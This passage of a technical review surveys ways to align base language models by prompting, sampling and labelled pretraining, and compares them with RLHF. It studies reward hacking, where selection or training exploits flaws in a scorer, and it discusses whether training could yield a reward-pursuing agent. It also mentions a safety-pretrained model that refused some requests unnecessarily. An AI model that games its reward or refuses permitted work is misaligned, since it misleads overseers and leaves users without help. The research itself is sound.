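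| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL outscored the tuned versions only on the first turn, and only for two models that Lin and colleagues had already used. It trailed by a wide margin on newer models, whose developers had probably become better at tuning. URIAL did worse on the second turn partly because all its examples were single exchanges. Extending the examples to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

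The examples also contribute less than they first seem to. Lin and colleagues always chose the most likely token after penalizing tokens already used, which helps prevent the repetition common in very probable text. With these settings and no examples, the base Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse at some other settings, while the tuned version scored about the same at all of them. Tuning thus seems to make good answers common enough that the sampling method hardly matters.

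The content of the examples matters as well as their style. With six examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 on the first turn of MT-Bench. When Zhao and colleagues moved each answer to the next question, so that no answer matched its question, the score fell to 2.13, below the 6.25 it got with no examples. Adding more good examples helped only until there were about 10 to 30. The 7.81 is somewhat inflated, because a search had picked three of the six examples for their effect on MT-Bench scores.

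Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents. For single questions, their results support the conditional claim, since a suitable context made base models' answers much better without changing the weights.

### Sampling until an answer passes

Researchers can't precisely control how much prompting shifts the model's probabilities, but they can use rejection sampling to draw answers from an exact target distribution. They sample complete answers until one passes a check for membership in the approved set S. The accepted answers follow the hard restriction of the model's distribution to S.

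The number of draws depends on how often the model produces an approved answer:

average number of draws = 1 / P(S | x)

If 5% of answers are approved, finding one takes 20 draws on average, but the number varies widely. A researcher needs 45 draws for a 90% chance of finding at least one. Kim and colleagues required some texts to contain the word "amazing", which appeared in one in 435 of Gemma-2B's samples. At that rate, a 90% chance takes about 1,000 draws.

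These figures assume a perfect check. If the check instead accepts 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, and only 5% of the model's answers are good, then 4.5% of all answers are good and accepted, while 4.75% are bad and accepted. More than half of the accepted answers are therefore bad. A frozen model's own "Yes" score could serve as the check, but its error rate matters most when good answers are rare.

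### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling sets the number of answers in advance. The model writes n answers, a scorer rates them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The method needs no threshold, so it works with any score that can rank answers.

A short calculation shows how far this moves the model's distribution. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the log of the ratio between the two densities is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, which gives

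KL(best-of-n ‖ model) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The bound is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.62 for n = 100. Many papers treated the formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However many samples are drawn, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most return the better output every time. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, which almost never repeat. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats.

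Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n samples scores higher than a fresh sample from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16, because each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to have the highest score. How often people prefer the best of n depends on how well the score tracks what they like.

Mistral 7B's average log-likelihood ranked 52.9% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly. If this score and human-judged quality follow a joint normal distribution, their correlation would be about 0.1. Generating 16 answers takes 16 times the computation of generating one, but the answer with the highest score would beat a random answer in only about 55% of human comparisons. A score that ranks 75% of pairs correctly, which is near the limit for trained reward models on human votes, would raise that share to about 83%.

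### When more samples make the answer worse

A flawed score can also make the selected answers worse. The highest-scoring answer in a large batch is often one whose quality the score overestimates, much as the winning bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly general conditions, as the number of sampled answers n grows, true quality either rises or falls steadily or changes direction exactly once. In the typical bad case, it rises and then falls. They call the turning point the hacking threshold.

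*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. Best-of-n got worse once n exceeded 16.

The likelihood trap is a flaw of this kind. In the GPT-2 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, fewer than 0.5% of random samples were probable enough to fall into it. If the share were 0.5%, a batch of 16 would contain at least one such continuation 8% of the time, and a batch of 500 would 92% of the time. Selecting by likelihood would pick one whenever it appeared, so a method that looks safe in a small test can fail at a larger n.

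One remedy is a less greedy method called soft best-of-n, which chooses each of the n answers with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). Setting λ = 0 gives a random choice, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, which closely approximates the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence. Their procedure for finding the hacking threshold needs answers with both the flawed score and a true one, so the researcher still has to collect some trustworthy judgements. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n but subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers whose reward estimates are uncertain, on the grounds that a reward model is accurate only for answers like those a model typically writes.

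Quantilising limits the damage more directly, by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the options that the original distribution would produce, instead of taking the option with the highest score. The idea came from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced it with the example of a system told only to make money on the stock market, which would have no reason to care whether it caused a crash.

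With q = 0.1, the method discards the lower-scoring 90% of answers and multiplies the probability of the rest by 10. The KL divergence is log(1/q), or 2.30 nats. Since no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the average of any non-negative harm also grows by at most that factor:

expected harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the model

Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and flawed answers score higher than all others. Best-of-16 returns a flawed answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 returns one at most 1% of the time, whether it draws 100 samples or 100,000. However, this protection depends on flawed answers being rare in the original model. If half of a base model's answers repeat a popular misconception that also raises their score, all of the quantiliser's answers could repeat it.

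### Steering while the model writes

Selection can only choose among complete answers, and a long answer may go wrong in its first sentence. Steering methods instead adjust the probabilities as the model writes. Pei and colleagues used one such method, prefix-adaptive decoding, to strengthen or reverse the effect of a sentence added to the prompt.

Reversing the effect of a sentence that announces toxic text lowered the average toxicity score of OPT-6.7B's continuations from 0.375 to 0.299 on the 1,000 most toxic prompts in the dataset. A method that used a separately trained classifier lowered it only to 0.355. Human raters called 56% of the ordinary continuations toxic and 44% of the steered ones, but found slightly fewer of the steered ones fluent. Steering also reduced gender bias in pronoun choice. The original model's probability of using a female pronoun differed from one half by 0.201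 on average. Steering cut this difference to 0.157, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes raised it to 0.254. However, the researcher has to know in advance what to steer the model away from.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, let the model judge its own text as it writes. At each stage the model proposes several short continuations. It extends one of them, then answers a multiple-choice question about whether the reply so far is harmful. "Harmless" counts as +1 and "harmful" as −1, and the program averages the scores from both orders of the options. It then rewinds to the starting point and tries again, choosing the continuation with the highest value of

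v + 2p × √N / (1 + n)

Here v is the continuation's average score, p is its probability, n is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all the candidates. Suppose the search has made one visit, to a continuation with a probability of 0.6 that the model then rated harmful. Its value is −1 + 0.6, or −0.4. An untried alternative with a probability of 0.1 has a value of 0.2, so the search tries that one next. When the search ends, the program keeps the most visited continuation and continues from there.

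On sensitive questions from HH-RLHF, the base model LLaMA 30B gave harmless answers 82.2% of the time with ordinary sampling and 97.0% with RAIN, according to GPT-4, and remained about as helpful. Ten human raters also found an improvement for Llama 2 13B, from 89.5% to 96.6%. RAIN's search took about four times as long as ordinary generation with the larger models.

RAIN worked much better on larger models because small models are less accurate at identifying harmful answers. Accuracy was 52% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, 81% for the 30-billion-parameter one, and 98% for Llama 2 70B. RAIN raised the smallest model's harmlessness by only 5 points.

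Li and colleagues also had each model generate 500 complete answers and select the one it rated highest. This left LLaMA 7B's harmlessness rate unchanged at 64.4% and brought LLaMA 30B's to 88.1%. They suggest that the space of possible answers is too large for random sampling. But most of LLaMA 30B's answers were harmless to begin with, so a batch of 500 will usually contain many harmless ones. The remaining failures are more likely due to errors in the model's ratings, and a larger batch creates more opportunities for such errors.

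RAIN is some of the most direct evidence that a base model can improve its own answers from what it learned in pretraining. The researchers supplied the criterion of harmlessness but no examples or labels. But harmlessness is a fairly clear criterion, and the experiments do not show that a base model could steer itself towards the better of two harmless answers.

Another search method, *Weak-to-Strong Search* by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, uses a small preference-tuned model to guide a large frozen one. The large model writes several continuations of each partial answer, and the search keeps those with the highest implicit reward under the small model, with its untuned version as the reference. Guidance from a tuned 7-billion-parameter model raised Llama 3 70B Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the small model won only about 10% of its own comparisons. Guidance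 from a tuned GPT-2 also improved the film reviews and summaries written by base models. The method still requires tuning the small model on preference data, so it is only partly free of fine-tuning.

### Sampling from a power of the distribution

None of the preceding methods relies on the model's likelihoods alone. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, do exactly that. They raise the probability of each complete answer to a power α and sample from the result:

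new p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^α

This is the distribution that sharpening aims for, reached by sampling instead of training.

Raising the probabilities of complete answers to a power differs from lowering the temperature, which raises the probability of each next token to a power and rescales at every step. Suppose an answer can begin with A or B. A leads to one complete answer, with a probability of 0.4, and B leads to three, each with a probability of 0.2, so the first token is B with a probability of 0.6. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.04, or 0.12, so A is sampled 57% of the time. Low temperature instead squares the first-token probabilities, giving 0.16 and 0.36, so A's share falls from 40% in the original model to 31%, even though it leads to the most probable complete answer.

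Sampling from the power distribution exactly would require adding up a quantity over every possible answer. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. In the simplest case, where the model proposes new text by ordinary sampling, the rule is

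chance of keeping the new text = min(1, (p(new) / p(old))^(α−1))

A more probable ending always replaces the old one. An ending half as probable replaces it one time in eight when α = 4. After ten attempted replacements, the model adds another block. Karan and Du estimate that this method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for their mathematics problems.

The largest gains were on problems with checkable answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% it reached after reinforcement learning. But lowering the temperature alone raised accuracy to 69.0% with no extra computation, so less than a quarter of the improvement came from the more elaborate sampler.

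AlpacaEval 2 is the more relevant test for human preferences. It contains 805 general requests, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own. The table gives length-adjusted win rates in percent.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.61 | 2.09 | 2.88 | 2.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.05 | 5.29 | 8.59 | 7.62 |
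| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 14.82 | 18.15 | 17.65 | 16.74 |

Power sampling improved on ordinary sampling every time, but only by 1 to 3 points. Qwen2.5-7B's gain of 1.5 points is about as large as the random error from 805 comparisons. Phi-3.5-mini, which is listed among the base models but is instruction-tuned, did slightly better with low temperature. Power sampling also beat a model trained by reinforcement learning, but this is not very impressive because that training used only mathematics problems and was not meant to make general answers more helpful.

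The ranking tests suggest that any gain should be small. Power sampling, like other forms of sharpening, helps only when the more probable answer is already the better one. This is true for many mathematics problems, but an answer's probability only weakly matches human votes.

The likelihood trap can also recur with this sampler. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it, with α = 4, to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME competition problems. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, accuracy was 10.0% with or without the sampler. On 30 problems from 2025, accuracy rose from 9.6% to 13.8%, but always choosing the most likely token gave 13.3%. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition nearly doubled, to 13.1%.

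Later work has mainly made sampling faster. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, rewrite text mostly near positions where the model's predictions are uncertain, since changes elsewhere rarely produce anything new. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many candidate answers in parallel and was 7 to 40 times as fast as the original sampler, with similar accuracy. These changes make the method more practical, but the target distribution is the same.

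### Labelling text during pretraining

Prompting a base model for answers people would approve of works badly, partly because ordinary text seldom states whether people approved of it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) added that information to the training text in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using a method they call conditional training. An automatic scorer rates each sentence or line, and a program inserts a "good" marker before those that score above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learns from all the text. To get good text later, the user starts the output with the "good" marker.

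The marker G therefore appears millions of times in the training data, in a consistent form. Unlike a phrase such as "highly rated answer", it conveys only what the scorer measured, including the scorer's mistakes, and whatever correlates with that.

The researchers compared conditional training with four other ways of using the same scores, and with standard pretraining.

| Objective | Treatment of the scored text |
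|---|---|
| Conditional training | Learn from everything, with a marker for good or bad |
| Filtering | Discard documents with a low average score |
| Unlikelihood training | Learn from good segments as usual, and lower the probability of the tokens in bad ones |
| Reward-weighted regression | Give each segment a weight that grows exponentially with its score |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Do the same, but weight by how far the score exceeds the model's own estimate |

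They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens for three tasks: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as names and email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's official style guide. A classifier trained on human labels scored the first task, and software tools scored the other two.

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and, of the five objectives, achieved the best overall balance between reducing undesirable text and preserving ability. Toxicity was still falling when training ended, so more data might have reduced it further. Filtering reduced undesirable text almost as much and did better than conditional training on code style. But on two of the three tasks it moved the model further from GPT-3's predictions than any other objective, which the researchers treat as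 a sign of lost ability. The two regression methods improved little on standard pretraining and considerably reduced the model's ability. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but hardly reduced personal information.

Conditionally trained models matched models with standard pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage and nearly matched them on language-understanding tasks, but they solved fewer programming problems and their output was somewhat less varied. They could also still be provoked into producing bad text. Prompts that InstructGPT wrote for this purpose kept getting more effective over ten rounds of refinement, although the conditionally trained models still behaved much better than the standard ones.

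Korbak and colleagues' most important comparison varied when feedback began. They took standard models that had seen half or nine-tenths of the data and used feedback only for the rest. On personal information, the score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. After ten rounds of attack, the model with feedback throughout was about as bad as a fine-tuned model after one round. It seems to be harder to remove unwanted behavior from a model than to prevent the model from learning it.

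However, the fine-tuned models in this comparison were trained with supervised learning. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because the results were not competitive, so the experiment does not compare labelled pretraining with effective RLHF. The models were also tiny by current standards. Software can check all three criteria sentence by sentence, but whether an explanation of malaria is clear and complete depends on the whole answer and the question, which makes it much harder to label across billions of tokens.

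Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied similar ideas to a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained a safety classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and used it to filter 600 billion tokens. To keep the information in harmful pages, they had another model rewrite many of them with context. For example, it turned a web page of lynching postcards into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They also turned very harmful texts into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why.

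Unlike Korbak and colleagues, Maini and colleagues mark only potentially unsafe passages. During generation, a search favours continuations after which the model is least likely to produce the marker, so the marker's probability serves as a score for the model's own text. With all their measures combined, the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful output fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, but this doesn't show how much the marker contributed. Performance on standard language benchmarks didn't fall, though the model refused some requests unnecessarily. Maini and colleagues also report that if a model learns the marker only in fine-tuning, later training on harmless data undoes that learning.

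*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the models' rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate. Both effects weakened after post-training but did not disappear. The paper describes the approach as a complement to post-training and reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. The approach needs no markers or new algorithms, since developers can add the documents to their existing data.

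The mechanism is probably the same one that makes prompts work. When a prompt describes an AI system about to act, the model draws on descriptions of such systems in its training text to predict what happens next. Changing those descriptions changes the prediction, even if none of the text is labeled for human approval. A base model's apparent values may therefore partly reflect what people have written about AI, and two base models of the same size can respond differently to the same prompt if their training text differs.

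### Cost and the source of the preferences

The table compares the methods by the work needed for each answer, where 1 is the cost of a single ordinary sample.

| Method | Cost per answer | Training needed | Source of the preference signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | About 1, plus a reusable prompt | None | Example answers chosen by researchers |
| Rejection sampling | 1 / P(approved), plus checking | None, unless the check is a trained model | The check |
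| Best-of-16 | 16, plus scoring | None, unless the scorer is a trained model | The scorer |
| Quantilising | At least 1/q, plus scoring | None, unless the scorer is a trained model | The scorer, limited by the model's own habits |
| Prefix-adaptive decoding | About 2 | None | A sentence describing the text to seek or avoid |
| RAIN | About 4 | None | The model's verdicts on a stated criterion |
| Power sampling | About 9 | None | The model's likelihoods |
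| Weak-to-strong search | Several samples, plus two small models | Preference tuning of a small model | The small model's preference data |
| Conditional training | 1 | A full pretraining run on scored text | A classifier or rule |
| Documents about AI | 1 | A changed pretraining mixture | The writers of the documents |

Power sampling and RAIN come closest to using only what a model learned in pretraining, so they depend most on the quality of the model's likelihoods or self-evaluations. If these rank close to 50% of labelled pairs correctly, drawing more samples won't help, so they are worth testing before running the extra computation.

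Whether fine-tuning would take less computation overall also depends on how many answers the model will write. Someone testing a base model on a few hundred questions can easily use nine times as much computation on each. The operator of a popular chatbot would need that much for every request, while a training run happens only once. Li and colleagues suggest using RAIN to write good answers and then fine-tuning the model on them, which would reduce the computation for each later answer but would change the model's weights.

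## Comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF does most of the work of finding good answers during training rather than at each request. Unlike the prompting and sampling methods, it changes the model's weights, but its target distribution is closely related to the one defined by conditioning on approval.

### The objective and its optimum

In its last stage, RLHF trains a model π to earn a high reward r(x, y) while staying close to the reference model π₀. The quantity it maximises is

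J(π) = average of r(x, y) over answers from π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The constant β sets the penalty, in units of reward, for each nat of divergence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that the model may otherwise exploit errors in the reward model. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty would be needed even with a perfect reward. Giving the single best answer every time earns the highest average reward, so a model trained to the optimum without the penalty would respond to every request for a poem about the sea with the same poem.

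The best possible π has a simple formula. Writing out the KL divergence puts the whole objective under one average:

J(π) = average of [ r(x, y) + β log π₀(y | x) − β log π(y | x) ]

Now define a distribution that multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward, with Z(x) as the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

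Taking logarithms shows that r + β log π₀ equals β log π* + β log Z. Substituting this into the average gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change Z(x), so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. Z(x) is infeasible to compute because it sums over every possible answer, so training can only approach π* by sampling answers and adjusting the weights.

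For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π*(A | x) / π*(B | x) = π₀(A | x) / π₀(B | x) × exp( (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β )

A reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Suppose the reference model gives "I don't know what malaria is" three times the probability of the CDC answer, and the reward model scores the CDC answer one point higher. The CDC answer's share of the two answers' combined probability rises from 25% to 71% at β = 0.5, and to more than 99.9% at β = 0.1.

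### The optimum as a conditional distribution

Korbak and colleagues connect this formula to Bayes' rule. If the reward is r(x, y) = β log P(G | x, y), then exp(r/β) is simply the probability of approval, and Z(x) becomes P(G | x), the average chance of approval for the prompt. The optimum is then

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × P(G | x, y) / P(G | x) = P(y | x, G)

This is the reference model conditioned on approval. A log-probability can't be positive, so the reward must not exceed zero. But adding the same constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, so any reward with an upper limit can be shifted to meet this condition.

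Nearly every reward therefore corresponds to conditioning on some event, though the event may not be human approval. If a reward model has learned to favour bullet points, the optimum is the reference model conditioned on the approval of an imaginary judge who likes bullet points. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for images people find beautiful might learn to predict a more beautiful world, the tastes of the particular raters, or the work of someone who wants to please them. They suggest asking people how likely an output is to have a stated property, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. If that isn't possible, they recommend a bounded reward, which limits how far training can move the probabilities.

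Ordinary reward models are not built to match the formula with its factor of β. If approval probabilities serve as the strengths in the Bradley–Terry model, r is log P(G | x, y) plus a constant, and the optimum becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × P(G | x, y)^(1/β)

This is the strengthened condition described earlier, with γ = 1/β, so only β = 1 gives ordinary conditioning. At β = 0.1, the log-odds of the CDC answer in the malaria example rise from −1.10 to 12.8.

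The value of β says little by itself about how often the trained model will succeed. For a yes-or-no reward, Dymetman derives the approval rate at the optimum:

log-odds of approval under π* = log-odds of approval under π₀ + 1/β

Reaching 90% approval requires a β of about 0.23 and a divergence of 1.76 nats if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, or a β of about 0.45 and a divergence of 0.37 nats if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman recommends choosing a target approval rate and calculating β from it, which requires only an estimate of how often the reference model succeeds.

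*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that π₀ is often a model already fine-tuned on example answers, as it was for InstructGPT. In that case, RLHF conditions a distribution that human demonstrations have already shaped, so its success is weaker evidence about what pretraining alone provides.

### Why training may miss the optimum

The derivation compares all possible distributions, but a real network can represent only some of them. Dymetman illustrates the problem this can cause with an example small enough to calculate exactly. Each answer has three tokens, each a 0, 1 or 2, and is valid if the first and last tokens match. The reference model produces valid answers about 35% of the time. The model in training conditions only on the previous token, so it cannot use the first token when it generates the third.

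Such a model can still succeed by repeating itself. At β = 0.2, 97% of its answers were 000, 111 or 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% were 000. The reference model restricted to valid answers would spread its probability over nine sequences. The same limited model could have come almost twice as close to that distribution, but only by producing some invalid answers, which the objective penalizes heavily when β is small. Large networks do not have such a crude memory limit, so the example illustrates a mechanism but cannot be used to estimate how strong the effect is in practice.

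Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the divergence. RLHF minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which is averaged over the trained model's own answers. It therefore penalises leaving out good answers much less than giving answers that are rare under π*. If π* splits its probability evenly between two good answers, a model that always gives one of them has a divergence of only 0.69 nats. For the same model, KL(π* ‖ π) would be infinite. They trained theorem-proving models on a range of divergences between these two. Divergences near KL(π ‖ π*) gave the best chance that a single proof was correct, while those near KL(π* ‖ π) gave the best chance that at least one of 256 attempts was.

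Others think the collapse comes from the target distribution itself. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that a weak penalty combined with equal rewards for correct answers tends to specify a concentrated distribution, with either direction of KL. The formula for π* makes this plausible, because equal rewards, like hard restriction, leave the relative probabilities of correct solutions unchanged. Better optimisation would not make the rare solution more common, so increasing variety would require changing the reward or the regulariser. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and treats KL penalties as one of several ways to counter it.

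A stronger penalty sometimes helps. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six values of β, from 0.001 to 0.3, on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. On the PantryPlan task, β = 0.3 kept the diversity score at 0.93, close to the initial 0.91, and the model solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, the model trained with the same penalty solved only 21% within eight attempts, compared with 82% for a method that replays correct solutions found earlier in training. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers an explanation for such contrasts. Staying close to the base model preserves useful variety if that model is capable but hinders learning if it is weak.

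### Conditioning as an alternative to reinforcement learning

Developers could also condition the model more directly by putting a human rating in front of each text, training the model to predict the next token as usual, and then prompting it with a high rating. This resembles conditional training with "good" and "bad" markers, except that the ratings can have many levels.

Some alignment researchers prefer this approach for current language models. A model that has learned the distribution of highly rated text should reproduce its variety, which is useful when a user wants several drafts to choose from. RLHF with a weak penalty tends to remove that variety. The user can also ask for a score that is high but that people regularly achieve, much as a quantiliser avoids the top of the scale. This makes the model less likely to produce answers that earn extreme scores by exploiting the raters'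 mistakes.

Despite these advantages, performance tends to be worse, because learning the whole distribution of text at every rating is harder than learning to produce good answers. The protection also weakens as the requested score becomes more extreme. Hubinger and colleagues warn that someone could easily ask for a reward far beyond anything in the training data, which they consider more dangerous than ordinary RLHF if users are careless.

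One objection is that answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-002 also lacked variety, even though OpenAI trained it to imitate highly rated samples and did not use RLHF. Observers at first blamed RLHF, but the cause might be excessive fine-tuning of any kind. However, text-davinci-002 is not a clean test of conditioning, because imitating selected outputs can amount to reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues regard the two as essentially the same. If a model learns perfectly from its own approved answers, its new distribution is π₀ × P(G | x, y), rescaled. Each further round multiplies by the approval probability again, so ten rounds give the RLHF optimum at β = 0.1. A fairer test would train a model on text with the full range of ratings and check whether its highly rated answers are as varied as those in the data.

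### Whether a trained model still behaves like a conditioned one

*Aligning language models with human preferences* distinguishes the mathematical result that the optimum of RLHF is a conditional distribution from the claim that the models RLHF produces in practice are best understood as pretrained predictors with a condition attached. Hubinger and colleagues call the second claim the RLHF conditioning hypothesis.

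The hypothesis matters most for behaviour in unfamiliar situations. If it is true, developers can reason about a trained model by asking what text would follow under the condition. If training has instead produced an agent that pursues reward, changing the condition may not change what it pursues. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways training might produce such an agent. A pretrained model must be able to predict goal-directed people, and training might keep the mechanisms for pursuing goals while discarding the rest of what the model uses for prediction. Alternatively, a complicated condition might take up more of the network's capacity than a simple goal from which the model could work out how to earn reward, so training might favour the goal. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

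If the Bayesian result carried over to practice, a KL penalty would help to keep the model a predictor. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what the penalty does. Human ratings are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy and tracked both scores. The true score, from the large reward model, rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted well:

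reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b log d)

best-of-n: true score = d × (a − b d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. Best-of-n gained and then lost true reward at much smaller KL divergences than reinforcement learning did, but reinforcement learning reached a higher peak when the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores. The same KL divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

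The explicit penalty did not increase true reward at any given divergence. It raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality, and otherwise acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the explicit penalty may not matter much as long as something limits the divergence. They also point out that Gao and colleagues measured reward, while the conditioning hypothesis is about how a model generalises. Two models can have the same reward and divergence but behave differently on new prompts, so the experiment can't settle the question.

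In the same study, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. RLHF with human labels would probably need more, because these comparisons came from a single, consistent judge and human annotators often disagree.

### The trade-off between reward and prior probability

The formula for π* also constrains how reward and likelihood vary together in a tuned model's output. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, start from its logarithm:

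log π*(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Averaged over many texts sampled from π*, the left side approaches −H, where H is the entropy of π*. Rearranging gives

average log π₀(y) + (average reward)/β ≈ log Z − H

The right side is a constant. They prove that, for any chosen level of accuracy, the probability that the approximation reaches it approaches one as the collection of texts grows. At β = 0.1, if one collection's average reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its average log-probability under the original model must be about 2 nats lower.

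To test this, they sampled answers to 1,000 prompts from an RLHF-tuned Llama 2 7B model, using five sampling methods at five temperatures each, and built many collections from these samples. Average reward and average log-probability under the untuned model had a correlation of −0.93 across collections, but the rank correlation across individual texts was +0.38. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship among individuals changes sign when one compares groups.

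If every collection were drawn in the same way, the correlation between the two averages would equal the correlation between the two scores on individual texts. The −0.93 must therefore come mainly from differences between the sampling settings. Higher temperatures produced text with lower probability under the untuned model and higher scores from the reward model. This helps in choosing a temperature, but it doesn't mean that the less probable of two answers is usually better.

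The positive figure bears more directly on whether a pretrained model's likelihoods track preference. It still combines answers to different prompts, so some of the correlation may come from prompts whose answers tend to be both predictable and highly scored. Also, a tuned model wrote all the texts, and a reward model scored them in place of people. Comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt would be a better test.

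### Why reinforcement learning helps at all

RLHF fits a reward model to human comparisons, then uses it to train the language model. The reward model seems to be an unnecessary step, because it learns about human preferences only from those comparisons, and generating more answers adds no new human judgements. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under idealised conditions, RLHF produces the same model as fitting the language model directly to the comparisons. The proof assumes that the reward model and the language model can express the same set of rewards, and that training finds the optimum.

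In practice, using a separate reward model helps. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts in two ways, with the same starting model, human comparisons and training algorithm. One version learned directly from the comparisons. For the other, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new training pair. GPT-4o preferred the second version's summaries, and the gap in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 points when the researchers reduced the number of comparisons. Training on the ranked summaries also improved a model that had already trained on the same human data.

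The researchers tested several explanations. If additional generated samples made the optimisation easier, more of them should have helped further, but nearly tripling the number of training examples barely changed the win rate. Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A fairly simple rule may be enough to recognise a good summary, while writing one requires a good choice at every token. The reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider language models that do well under some simple rule.

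If this explanation is right, the benefit should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, and the gain shrank to about one point. In another, the reward counted how many words a summary shared, in order, with a human-written reference, and the extra step brought no gain. A judge would need to know the reference to apply this rule, and a writer who knew it could copy it. Reward models much smaller than the language model also selected summaries about as well as larger ones, which fits the idea that the rule for judging summaries is simple. All the evidence comes from one task and one family of models, and the training used an online form of DPO instead of the reinforcement learning algorithm in standard RLHF.

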